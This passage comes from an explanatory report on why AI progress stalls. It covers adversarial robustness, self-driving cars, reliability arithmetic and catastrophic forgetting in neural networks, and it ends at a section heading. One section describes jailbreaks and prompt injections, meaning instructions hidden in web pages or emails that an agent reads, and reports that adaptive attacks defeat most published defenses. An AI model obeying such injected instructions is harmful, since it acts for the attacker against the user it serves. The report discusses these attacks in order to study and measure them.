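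Steinhardt's contestants expected the best robust accuracy to reach 70.4% by June 2022, but it was 66.6%, the same as in March 2021. This was the only one of the four benchmarks to fall short of the forecast. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored only MATH and MMLU, so the comparison for robust accuracy covers just one year. Later progress was slow too. The record reached 71% in 2023, Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 74% in 2024, and the best score in Bunzel's 2026 audit is 75.28%. From 2021 to 2024, robust accuracy rose by 0.42 in log-odds, while MATH accuracy rose by about 5.5.

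More computation would not help much. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to adversarial training and found that accuracy would level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. They also showed people some of the images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that people would score about 90% too, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer fit their labels. The human test was small, but it suggests that the highest achievable score is well below 100%, so the best models, at 75%, are somewhat closer to human performance than they would be if people scored 100%.

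Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why tiny changes to an image can fool a network. They sampled the images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence, most of which look like noise to a person. For an ordinary network, these images vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, whereas real photographs of a class vary in only about 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every point in the space, so a tiny change is enough to make the network classify any dog as a cat. Across 18 networks, those whose sets extended in fewer directions were more robust, as the explanation predicts. But this is a correlation, and it doesn't give developers a way to reduce the number of directions, which was still far above 20 in even the most robust networks.

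### Attacks on language models

Language models face two related kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material, such as a web page or an email, that an AI agent reads while working for someone other than the attacker. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these problems are harder than the image problem, which they call a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

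With images, everybody agrees on what a successful attack is, the rule of 8 steps limits the attacker, and researchers can use calculus to find alterations close to the worst possible. Someone attacking a language model can write anything. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that judge makes mistakes and can be fooled. People still find better attacks than automatic search does, so a developer can't find the worst case just by running a program.

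Defenses have still improved. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), prompt injections succeeded less often as 2025 went on, though sophisticated attackers remained a problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse, between two models released six months apart. Slowing attackers that much is very valuable for many purposes, even though a benchmark that measures only whether any attack works would show no progress.

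Published results often overstate how well defenses work. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defenses for language models, adapting their methods to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more collected attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may consist of the same attack many times over. In August 2026, the software security group OWASP still ranked prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

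### Self-driving cars

In 2004, the American defense research agency DARPA offered a million dollars for a robot vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert. The best one got a little over seven miles. The next year, five vehicles completed a similar course. Google started a self-driving car project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have access to self-driving cars within five years. In 2016, Ford promised cars without steering wheels for taxi services by 2021. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

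Google's project, now called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. By early 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Companies in China, including Baidu, also run driverless taxis in several cities. These services operate only in areas the companies have chosen and tested, and no car can yet drive anywhere a person can, in any weather. Brin's date was three to seven years too early for a limited service. Ford's partner company Argo AI closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024.

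Cruise's decline began with an event that hardly any test would have included. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is usually sensible after a collision, but this dragged her about 20 feet and did serious harm.

Any one kind of odd driving situation is very unlikely, but there are many kinds. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds and a car meets each once in a million miles on average, so that it meets one of them about every 1,000 miles. After a million test miles, developers would still not have seen about 37% of the kinds (e^(−1)), and would have seen most of the others only once or twice. Ten times as much driving would show them nearly all of these kinds, but situations that occur once in ten million miles would then cause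 most of the remaining trouble.

Odd situations also come in clusters. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Testing one car at one dark light would not have revealed this backlog.

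People also change their behavior around driverless cars. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilize one by putting a traffic cone on its hood, which no record of earlier human driving could have prepared it for.

### The arithmetic of reliability

A small chance of failure at each step matters more in longer tasks, just as a model is less likely to get all 30 tokens of an answer right than any one of them. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, a 100-step task succeeds 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of the time.

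| Success rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

A demonstration of a few steps looks almost perfect in all three rows. But on a 1,000-step task, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of success from almost zero to more than a third. Real tasks are easier than this calculation suggests when a system can notice and fix its mistakes. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of those errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which moves it down a row.

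Showing that failures are rare takes a lot of testing. If a car fails r times per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a failure is about e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once per million miles, a company needs a distance so long that a car failing exactly that often would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−n/1,000,000) = 0.05, so n = 1,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3.0 million miles

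If the car fails once, the requirement rises to 4.7 million. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever developers change the software, because the new version might fail where the old one did not.

Deaths are far rarer. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver, which is too few to show much about deaths but enough for more common events. In Waymo's own comparison, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have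 had over the same distance.

### Worst cases, adapting opponents and slow feedback

Go programs have mastered the game against people who play normally, but not against an opponent looking for the worst case, so the choice of standard matters. By 2017, Go programs beat every human player. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though it would lose to ordinary amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur player, learned its strategy and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games.

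A worst-case standard doesn't always cause a long delay. One false step makes a proof invalid, which is as strict as any rule for cars, and AI still proved theorems that people could not. A model's failed proofs do no harm because a program rejects them and the model tries again, whereas a car gets only one attempt at each intersection. With a reliable checker, ten independent attempts at the 100-step task, each with a 37% chance of success, give a 99% chance of at least one success.

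An opponent that adapts can sometimes help a system improve. Go programs became strong by playing against copies of themselves, which adapted as they did. The developers of an image classifier can likewise train it against attacks, but the attacker then studies the finished model and chooses a method the developers may not have considered.

Feedback is slow for self-driving cars because a dangerous situation may come up once in a million miles, and simulators mostly reproduce situations that developers already know about. Slow feedback can't explain the delay in robustness on CIFAR-10, where a computer can attack an image in seconds. So only self-driving has all three difficulties, and a problem can take a long time to solve even when feedback is fast.

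### Moravec's paradox and Epoch's warning

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed what is now called Moravec's paradox: computers could do well on intelligence tests or at checkers but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He argued that animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has made human brains extremely good at both, and people don't notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because their brains are not very good at it. A task that feels easy to people may therefore be difficult to automate.

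Self-driving, robustness to altered images and mathematics all fit Moravec's paradox, but test results in image and speech recognition don't. Moravec expected seeing and hearing to be hard for computers, yet they matched people on a standard test of image recognition in 2015 and on one of transcribing telephone calls in about 2016, long before they could write Olympiad proofs. These tests measured average accuracy, and the image classifiers were still easy to fool, so the paradox is more accurate as a claim about human-level reliability than about test scores.

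Epoch AI published a related warning, *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025). Erdil accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI already does passably, but thinks it works poorly for tasks that AI can't do at all. People who extrapolate tend to imagine future AI as a better version of today's, and have been wrong several times. In 2013, the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do best where a programmer could write down rules for every contingency. A few years later, many people saw AI systems as machines for making predictions. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do had no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions.

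Erdil suggests asking how hard a task is in itself, with the human brain as proof that it is possible. A brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. Companies already train models with that much computation, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, and people have so far used up to 10³⁰ in their own search. If every power of ten between these figures is equally likely to be enough, and the human total grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding such an algorithm by then is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to 10% for uncertainty about the method, but adds that the true chance should be significantly higher, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The result depends heavily on the assumption that all powers of ten are equally likely, for which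 there is little evidence.

His prediction about the order in which AI would reach human level at different tasks has been more accurate. He expected this to happen first where AI has more data than people do and where the brain has no specially efficient algorithm. He therefore concluded that scientific reasoning was exposed to automation, although an influential 2023 study had treated the need for scientific skills as a sign that a job was protected. He wrote this in March 2025, before AI reached Olympiad gold or solved famous open problems.

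### Testing the explanations as predictions

Anyone can explain a delay after it has happened. A fairer test is to turn the explanations into a list of conditions and apply them using only what people knew at the time. Four conditions favor a quick solution:

1. A program can check the result within minutes.
2. Failed attempts do little harm, so developers can discard them.
3. The target stays the same, or developers can simulate whatever adapts.
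4. Existing systems already succeed occasionally.

The opposites of the first three items make a long delay more likely. The table shows how the list applies to six problems, where "quick" means within about five years.

| Problem and date of judgment | Cheap check | Harmless failures | Fixed or simulated target | Occasional success | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the best Go players, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a handicap | Quick | Solved in 2016 |
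| MATH, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.9% | Quick | About 95% in 2024 |
| Famous open problems in mathematics, 2024 | Yes, in Lean | Yes | Yes | No | Probably quick | Several solved in 2026 |
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2021 | Upper bound only | No | No | 66.6% | Slow | About 75% in 2024 |
| Driving anywhere a person can, 2015 | No | No | No | Yes | Slow | Limited areas only |
| Continual learning, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | On small tests | Quick | Still open |

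The list is right about five of the six cases, but these are well-known cases with known outcomes, and other choices would have given a worse result. Factoring large numbers meets the first three conditions and has stayed hard for decades. Go also met them in the 1980s, when programs played like beginners, and strong programs took another 30 years. The fourth condition rules out both cases, but it would also have ruled out the open problems in mathematics, where AI had no successes in 2024.

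Even taken at face value, six cases support only weak forecasts. Three of the four problems listed as quick were solved within five years, and neither of the two listed as slow was. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group, a standard correction for small samples, gives a 67% chance of solving a "quick" problem within five years and a 25% chance for a "slow" one. If Waymo's 2020 service in Phoenix counts as solving self-driving, the estimate for slow problems rises to 50%, and most of the difference between the two groups disappears.

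Continual learning is the list's clear failure. In 2017, researchers could train a small network on one task and then another, and automatically measure how much of the first it had lost. They could repeat this as often as they liked, with no opponent and no danger to anyone. According to the list, the problem should have been solved by about 2022. One possible defense is that no program was checking the right result, because these tests used a few short tasks, whereas people want a model that keeps everything it knows through years of new experience. But this defense makes an exception only for the problem that stayed open, so it describes what happened rather than predicting it. A critic could have raised the objection in 2017, but the same critic could have objected in 2021 that MATH checked only final answers and not reasoning, and AI learned to reason anyway.

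Moravec's paradox is a better guide here. Animals learn continually without apparent effort, so the paradox would have put continual learning among the hard problems, although neither it nor the list gives a date.

Still, some people did use these ideas in advance. RAND published its calculation in 2016, when companies were promising driverless cars within five years. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said that nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive itself in all conditions. RAND and Pratt were right for the reasons they gave. Distinguishing problems with harmless failures from those where every failure counts helps predict how long a system will take to get from a good demonstration to reliable use. It helps much less with problems like continual learning, where researchers could test as many ideas as they liked but didn't find one that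 worked well enough.

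## Why a neural network forgets what it learned

The basic cause of forgetting is that new training overwrites weights that old abilities rely on. This is simple enough to show in a model with only two weights, which makes it more surprising that the problem has stayed open.

### Shared weights and conflicting gradients

A programmer can usually change one function of an ordinary program without touching the others, because each function is in a separate piece of code. A neural network has no such separation, so one weight may affect both how a language model translates French and how it adds numbers.

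The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. When a hospital fine-tunes a model on medical questions, the loss depends only on the model's answers to those questions, so the gradient doesn't measure how the step affects the model's ability to read a long letter.

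Call the old task A, the new task B, and their gradients g_A and g_B. A small step of size η on task B changes the loss on task A by about

ΔL_A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

To get the dot product g_A · g_B, we multiply the two numbers for each weight and add up the results. If it is positive, training on B also improves A. If it is zero, A stays about the same. If it is negative, the gradients point in opposing directions and the step makes A worse, which researchers call interference.

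Ordinary training involves the same conflicts, but developers shuffle the data, so if one step damages the model's French, another batch of French text soon repairs it. Wolfe points out in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* that forgetting becomes very likely when the new data come from a different distribution than the old.

### An example with two weights

Consider a model with weights w = (w₁, w₂) whose answer to an input x = (x₁, x₂) is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its loss is half the squared error. In task A, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 1. In task B, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 0.

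Training on A starts with the weights at (0, 0). The gradient is the error times the input, so each step moves only the first weight, and training ends at (1, 0). The model then trains on B, where its answer is 1 instead of 0. Both parts of B's input are 1, so training lowers both weights equally until they add up to 0, at (0.5, −0.5). The model gets B right, but its answer on A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

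The weights (1, −1) would solve both tasks, but nothing in B's data shows that the first weight should stay at 1. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) explains that gradient descent on a linear model stops at the weights nearest its starting point that fit the current task. Training on B therefore stops at (0.5, −0.5), which is 0.71 away from the starting weights (1, 0), while (1, −1) is 1 away.

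The gradients of A and B conflict from the second step on B. At (1, 0), A's loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. After one step of size 0.1 on B, the weights are (0.9, −0.1), where A's gradient is (−0.1, 0) and B's is (0.8, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.08, and every further step on B raises A's loss.

If the model returns to A, then to B, and so on, it gradually learns both:

| Training stage | Weights at the end | Answer on A (target 1) | Answer on B (target 0) |
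|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | (0.75, −0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| A | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | (0.875, −0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |

Each round of training on A and then B halves the distance to (1, −1). After ten rounds, the answer on A is 0.999 right after training on B. Training on both tasks at once also leads to (1, −1). The model could fit both tasks, and it forgot A only because it was trained on one task at a time.

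How much the network forgets depends on how much the inputs overlap. A small step on B changes the answer on A by −η times the error on B times the dot product of the two inputs, which is 1 here. If B's input were (0, 1), the dot product would be zero and training on B would not change the answer on A. Evron and colleagues showed that worst-case forgetting after one round is greatest when the two inputs are at an angle of 45°, as they are here. Very similar tasks cause little forgetting at first, but that forgetting fades slowly. At 10°, each round closes only 3% of the remaining gap.

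Inputs to a language model often overlap heavily. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) derived a similar rule for a simple network that stores facts. Learning one fact shifts the network's internal representation of every fact with a similar input. "Where was Anna born?" and "Where was Omar born?" differ by one word, so learning the answer to one also shifts the representation of the other.

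### Stability and plasticity

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network sums involving the number one, such as 1 + 4, and then sums involving the number two. The network soon forgot the first set. They also simulated an experiment in which people learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one. People still remembered roughly half of the first list, but the network remembered almost none of it.

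In 1990 Roger Ratcliff found similar failures in network models of recognition memory. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones, and further learning could make them worse at telling studied items from unstudied ones. According to an early paper that Wolfe quotes, the problem had received little attention, perhaps because people sometimes described the interference as "mild or readily avoided".

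Researchers usually describe the difficulty as a trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (being able to learn new ones). In the two-weight example, a developer could protect A by stopping halfway through the training on B, at (0.75, −0.25). The answer on A would be 0.75 instead of 0.5, but the answer on B would be 0.5 instead of 0. Freezing the weights at (1, 0) would give perfect stability and no plasticity.

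This trade-off is not always necessary, since the weights (1, −1) get both A and B right. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting in Language Models* that it depends on whether training includes some signal about the old data and whether the model has spare capacity. The two-weight model has enough capacity for A and B, but its training lacks a signal about the old data. Suppose we add a task C with input (0, 1) and right answer 1. A needs the first weight to be 1, C needs the second to be 1, and B needs them to add up to 0. No choice of weights meets all three conditions, so even training on all the data at once would leave errors.

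### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning anything new. This loss of plasticity is separate from forgetting, because a network that has forgotten its old tasks may still learn the next one well. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) designed experiments to isolate this loss.

Researchers paired the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, to make about half a million possible tasks. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. They trained networks on one pair after another and tested them only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs didn't count against them. The tasks were equally hard on average, so a falling score meant that the networks were learning less well. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but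 by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognize five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still training it on the old classes. They compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes it lowered accuracy, and by the end the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch.

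They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk while changing the friction of the floor every two million steps. With a standard reinforcement learning method, the robot walked well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Its performance collapsed even when the friction stayed constant, because a robot that changes how it walks also changes the data it learns from.

Part of the explanation is that many of the network's units, the small functions that make it up, stopped responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If this happens on every training example, its gradient is also zero, so training can't fix it. The weights also grew larger, and the remaining units became more alike. Some common training techniques, including the Adam optimizer, made the problem worse, while continually resetting a few little-used units prevented it.

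These were small networks by current standards. Dohare and colleagues wrote that a systematic study of large language models was impossible because a single training run costs millions of dollars. Their results therefore don't show how soon a large language model would lose plasticity, but they do show that solving forgetting might not be enough for a model that has to learn for years.

### How researchers measure forgetting

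Researchers usually train a model on several tasks in order and test it on all the tasks so far after each one. Suppose a model gets these scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90% | | |
| After training on task 2 | 94% | 80% | |
| After training on task 3 | 70% | 72% | 95% |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, which is 79%. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks since the model learned them. Task 1 fell by 20 points and task 2 by 8, so backward transfer is −14 points. It can also be positive, and *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for improvements on old tasks that come from learning new ones. Wolfe describes a related measure that compares each final score with the model's best score on that task. Task 1 peaked at 94%, so the average loss on the first two tasks is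 16 points by this measure.

Average accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that forgets from one that learns poorly. A model that kept its 90% and 80% on the first two tasks but reached only 67% on task 3 would also average 79%, with a backward transfer of zero.

Even a score that doesn't change can hide forgetting. If a model forgets one American president and learns another, its accuracy stays the same. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterward. They subtract the number of such changes that lucky guesses would produce. For questions with k options, this number, as a share of all questions, is

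(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

where a is accuracy before training and b is accuracy afterward. Suppose a model scores 60% both times on a four-option test, but 10% of its answers have gone from right to wrong. Guessing explains 0.4/3 × 0.4, or about 5.3%, which leaves 4.7% as forgetting. The overall score would have suggested none.

### How much language models forget

How much a network forgets varies widely with the kind of training. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) describes fine-tuning all 8 billion weights of the language model Llama3-8B to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model's accuracy on this task rose from 82% to 89%, but its average on four general tests fell from 62% to 14%. Its score fell from 79% to 7.5% on school mathematics problems, from 59% to zero on programming, and to about the level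 of guessing on a broad knowledge test.

Harmon and colleagues found much less forgetting in models that companies and research groups had prepared for use. They used 12 benchmarks to compare nearly 30 models before and after further training. Training on large collections of code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting, and so did training to follow instructions. Models trained to follow instructions lost some knowledge, especially about culture, but improved at mathematics. The most likely reason for the difference from the Llama3-8B result is that companies train on large, varied data sets, while many experiments use one narrow task. Harmon and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and their benchmarks cover only some of what people use models for. Thede and colleagues note that most earlier studies of forgetting tested only a small fraction of the relevant abilities.

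Some of the lost accuracy comes from changes in how a model responds. Harmon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on code, which may add code to its reply when asked about a US president, making the answer hard to extract. Showing the model a few examples of the expected format helps. Llama3-8B may also have scored zero on programming partly because it no longer responded with programs, though the score alone isn't enough to tell.

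### Whether the knowledge is erased or hidden

Palit and colleagues looked for a case where they could tell the two apart. They trained a small language model on invented biographies of two groups of people. For each kind of fact, such as hometown, they split the possible answers into two sets, one for each group. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's set, without repeating any of the old facts.

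The model's recall of the first group's facts collapsed before it had learned the new facts. As it learned them, its recall partly came back without it seeing the first group's facts again, so the knowledge must have survived the collapse. After that, recall declined slowly and did not recover. When the new people's answers came from both sets, recall only declined slowly, without the early collapse.

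At first, every new fact pushes the model toward the same set of answers, and because the questions are so similar, the push affects the old facts too. Suppose the model gives Boston, the right answer for someone in the first group, a score of 5. The best wrong answer in Boston's set scores 3, and the best answer in the other set scores 2. If training raises every score in the other set by 4, its best answer reaches 6 and the model gets the question wrong, but Boston still has the highest score in its own set. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared push interferes with them, so further training reduces it and Boston has the highest score overall again. Meanwhile, changes to individual facts build up and cause the slow decline.

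Palit and colleagues tested this explanation by subtracting the common shift from the scores, and the collapse disappeared. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, trained on real text. When the new facts were about invented people with random answers, the model's recall of old facts fell, recovered and slowly declined, as before. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. The manufacturer is partly predictable from the kind of product, so the common shift stayed useful and training didn't reverse it. In both cases, removing the single largest pattern from the change in each set of weights restored most of the old facts, while removing a random pattern of the same size did nothing. The edit also made the model forget some of the new facts.

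These experiments show that a large drop in accuracy can happen mostly because a model loses access to facts it still stores. Palit and colleagues cite other work in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored abilities that a model seemed to have lost. But the slow decline was a real loss, and it would have much more time to build up in a model that learns continually. Palit and colleagues studied only facts, in one pretrained model, so skills such as reading long documents might behave differently.

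### Model size and pretraining

Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store only about two to four bits per weight, which means a model with 6 million weights can hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They trained one such model on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per weight, and another on only 20 per weight. Then they fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing how the models handled earlier text. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one was nearly full, so it could learn Spanish only by losing some of its English.

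Larger models also forgot less when Marek and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss. Companies often choose small models anyway because they are cheap to run, and train some of them on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. This makes the models better at release but probably harder to update. A lower learning rate, which makes each change to the weights smaller, also reduces forgetting, but training then takes more steps.

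Harmon and colleagues likewise found that larger models usually forgot less, but they also cite an earlier study by Yun Luo and colleagues in which larger models forgot more. This may be because larger models have more knowledge to lose, while a model that starts out guessing on a test can't forget anything on it.

### What mathematicians have proved

The best-understood case is a linear model, like the one with two weights, learning tasks that a single set of weights could solve perfectly. In 2022, Evron and colleagues proved by constructing an example that even this model can forget almost everything if the tasks come in the worst possible order and each appears only once. They also proved that forgetting shrinks toward zero if the tasks repeat in a fixed cycle or come up at random.

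Later work improved the guarantees for random order. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) proved in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* that average forgetting after k rounds of training is at most proportional to 1/k^(1/4), however many weights the model has. A similar bound holds when no task repeats, so a random order can be enough by itself if the sequence is long. This guarantee is weak, because making the bound ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) proves that a suitable penalty on changing the weights achieves a rate of 1/k, the best possible in the worst case, so the same reduction takes only ten times as many rounds.

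These guarantees don't hold for nonlinear models. In the two-weight example, the weights that solve A form one straight line and those that solve B form another, and alternating between the tasks leads to the point where the lines cross. In a nonlinear model, the solutions can form curves that come close in one place and cross somewhere else, so training can go back and forth across the gap forever. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tasks and four weights in which the model keeps forgetting although a joint solution exists. The paper's guarantee of success applies only when training starts close enough to a joint solution.

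Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, call any continual learner optimal if, after every task, its weights still meet a fixed standard on all the tasks so far. Each task has a set of weights that meet the standard, and the learner has to find weights that belong to all of these sets. If the sets can be complicated enough, even deciding whether they overlap is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method can handle every case unless P = NP.

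They also proved that, under mild conditions, an optimal learner needs what they call perfect memory. After task A in the two-weight example, the learner has to remember the weights (1, 0) and also that the first must stay at 1 while the second is free to change. With that information, it could go directly to (1, −1) when task B arrived. In general, it must keep track of every kind of solution that the tasks so far allow, because a later task might rule out all but one.

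Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, calculated how much memory a learner needs when some error is allowed. If the learner sees each task only once, the worst-case requirement grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so there is no saving over training a separate model for each. If it goes through the whole sequence ten times, with 1,000 tasks and a permitted error of 1%, the part of the requirement that depends on these two numbers falls from about 100,000 to about 10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

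None of these proofs settles whether practical continual learning is possible. NP-hardness describes the worst case. Training even a very small neural network is NP-hard, yet people routinely train large ones. Real tasks have a lot in common, and users would accept a model that keeps nearly all its abilities. Memory that grows with the number of tasks may also be practical, since companies already store huge amounts of text. The positive results are just as limited. They assume that one set of weights can satisfy every task, which fails when the correct answer to a question changes, such as who holds an office. The guarantees for linear models also cover only errors on the training examples, but users mostly ask new questions.

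### How brains may avoid the problem

People forget too, but learning to drive doesn't make them forget how to ride a bicycle. The best-known explanation is complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995. It holds that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and mixes them with older memories, much as developers shuffle training data. In sleeping rats, cells in the hippocampus do repeat patterns recorded earlier in the day. Brains may also keep changes more local than gradient descent does. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'* (2026) describes a computer model in which the brain can block signals to individual dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its input. In the model, this lets the same neurons store several memories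 without new ones erasing old ones, but experiments have not yet confirmed that real brains work this way.

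## Methods meant to prevent forgetting, and what they achieve

The oldest way to reduce forgetting in neural networks is to keep training the network on old examples while it learns from new ones, much as brains may protect old memories by replaying them. Developers can also penalize changes to important weights, add new weights for each task, or confine each update to a few weights. Since 2025, several groups have also reduced forgetting by training models on answers the models wrote themselves. All of these methods help to some degree, but researchers have mostly tested them on short sequences of tasks and on models far smaller than the leading ones.

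### Replay

Replay stores examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into later training. In the two-weight example above, task A has the input (1, 0) and target 1, and task B has the input (1, 1) and target 0. Keeping A's example while training on B leads to the weights (1, −1), which solve both tasks.

Replay doesn't change the model's design or slow it down in use, but it requires storage and extra training, and the stored examples may be private. Wolfe describes ways to keep the store small, such as choosing the most representative examples, compressing them, or training a second model to generate substitutes. Replay is harder with language models because their general abilities come from a huge amount of text that the developer often hasn't released, so a hospital that downloads an open model, for example, may not have the text to replay.

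Researchers also have to decide when to replay. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a schedule from research on human memory, in which people review material after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 days. It measures a model's "days" by how far the weights have moved, with the distance covered in the first 24 training steps counting as one day. If the steps then become half as large, the second day takes 48 steps. During each replay, the method also penalizes movement away from the weights at the end of the previous task, and the penalty is stronger when the weights have been changing quickly.

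Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights on three sequences of tasks. Each task had 1,000 training examples, and the replay methods could keep 2% of them, or 20 per task. The table gives each method's average score across all tasks after training on the last one. Joint training, which uses all the data at once, serves as the upper bound. EWC is a penalty method and O-LoRA is an added-weight method, both explained below.

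| Method | 5 text classification tasks | 15 mixed tasks | 15 text generation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 |
| EWC | 51.0 | 44.8 | 32.9 |
| O-LoRA | 59.4 | 54.1 | 23.7 |
| Simple replay | 65.8 | 65.1 | 34.6 |
| FOREVER | 72.9 | 69.4 | 42.1 |
| Joint training | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

Averaged over the three sequences, simple replay closed about two thirds of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and joint training. FOREVER closed 83%, and another replay method based on the human forgetting curve closed 80%. Keeping even 20 examples per task therefore matters much more than the exact schedule. FOREVER also beat that other method by small margins on larger models. With a Llama model of 8 billion weights, FOREVER scored 50.6 on the text generation tasks, compared with 49.0 for the other method.

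Replay takes more computation as the number of tasks grows. With 20 stored examples from each earlier task, a model learning its 15th task would see 280 old examples alongside 1,000 new ones. By its 1,001st task, it would see 20,000 old examples, and one pass through the data would take 21 times as long as a pass through the new examples alone. A developer could cap the total number of old examples, but then the model would practice each old task less and less. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies already train models in many stages, so replay would have to preserve the results of every stage.

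### Penalties on changing important weights

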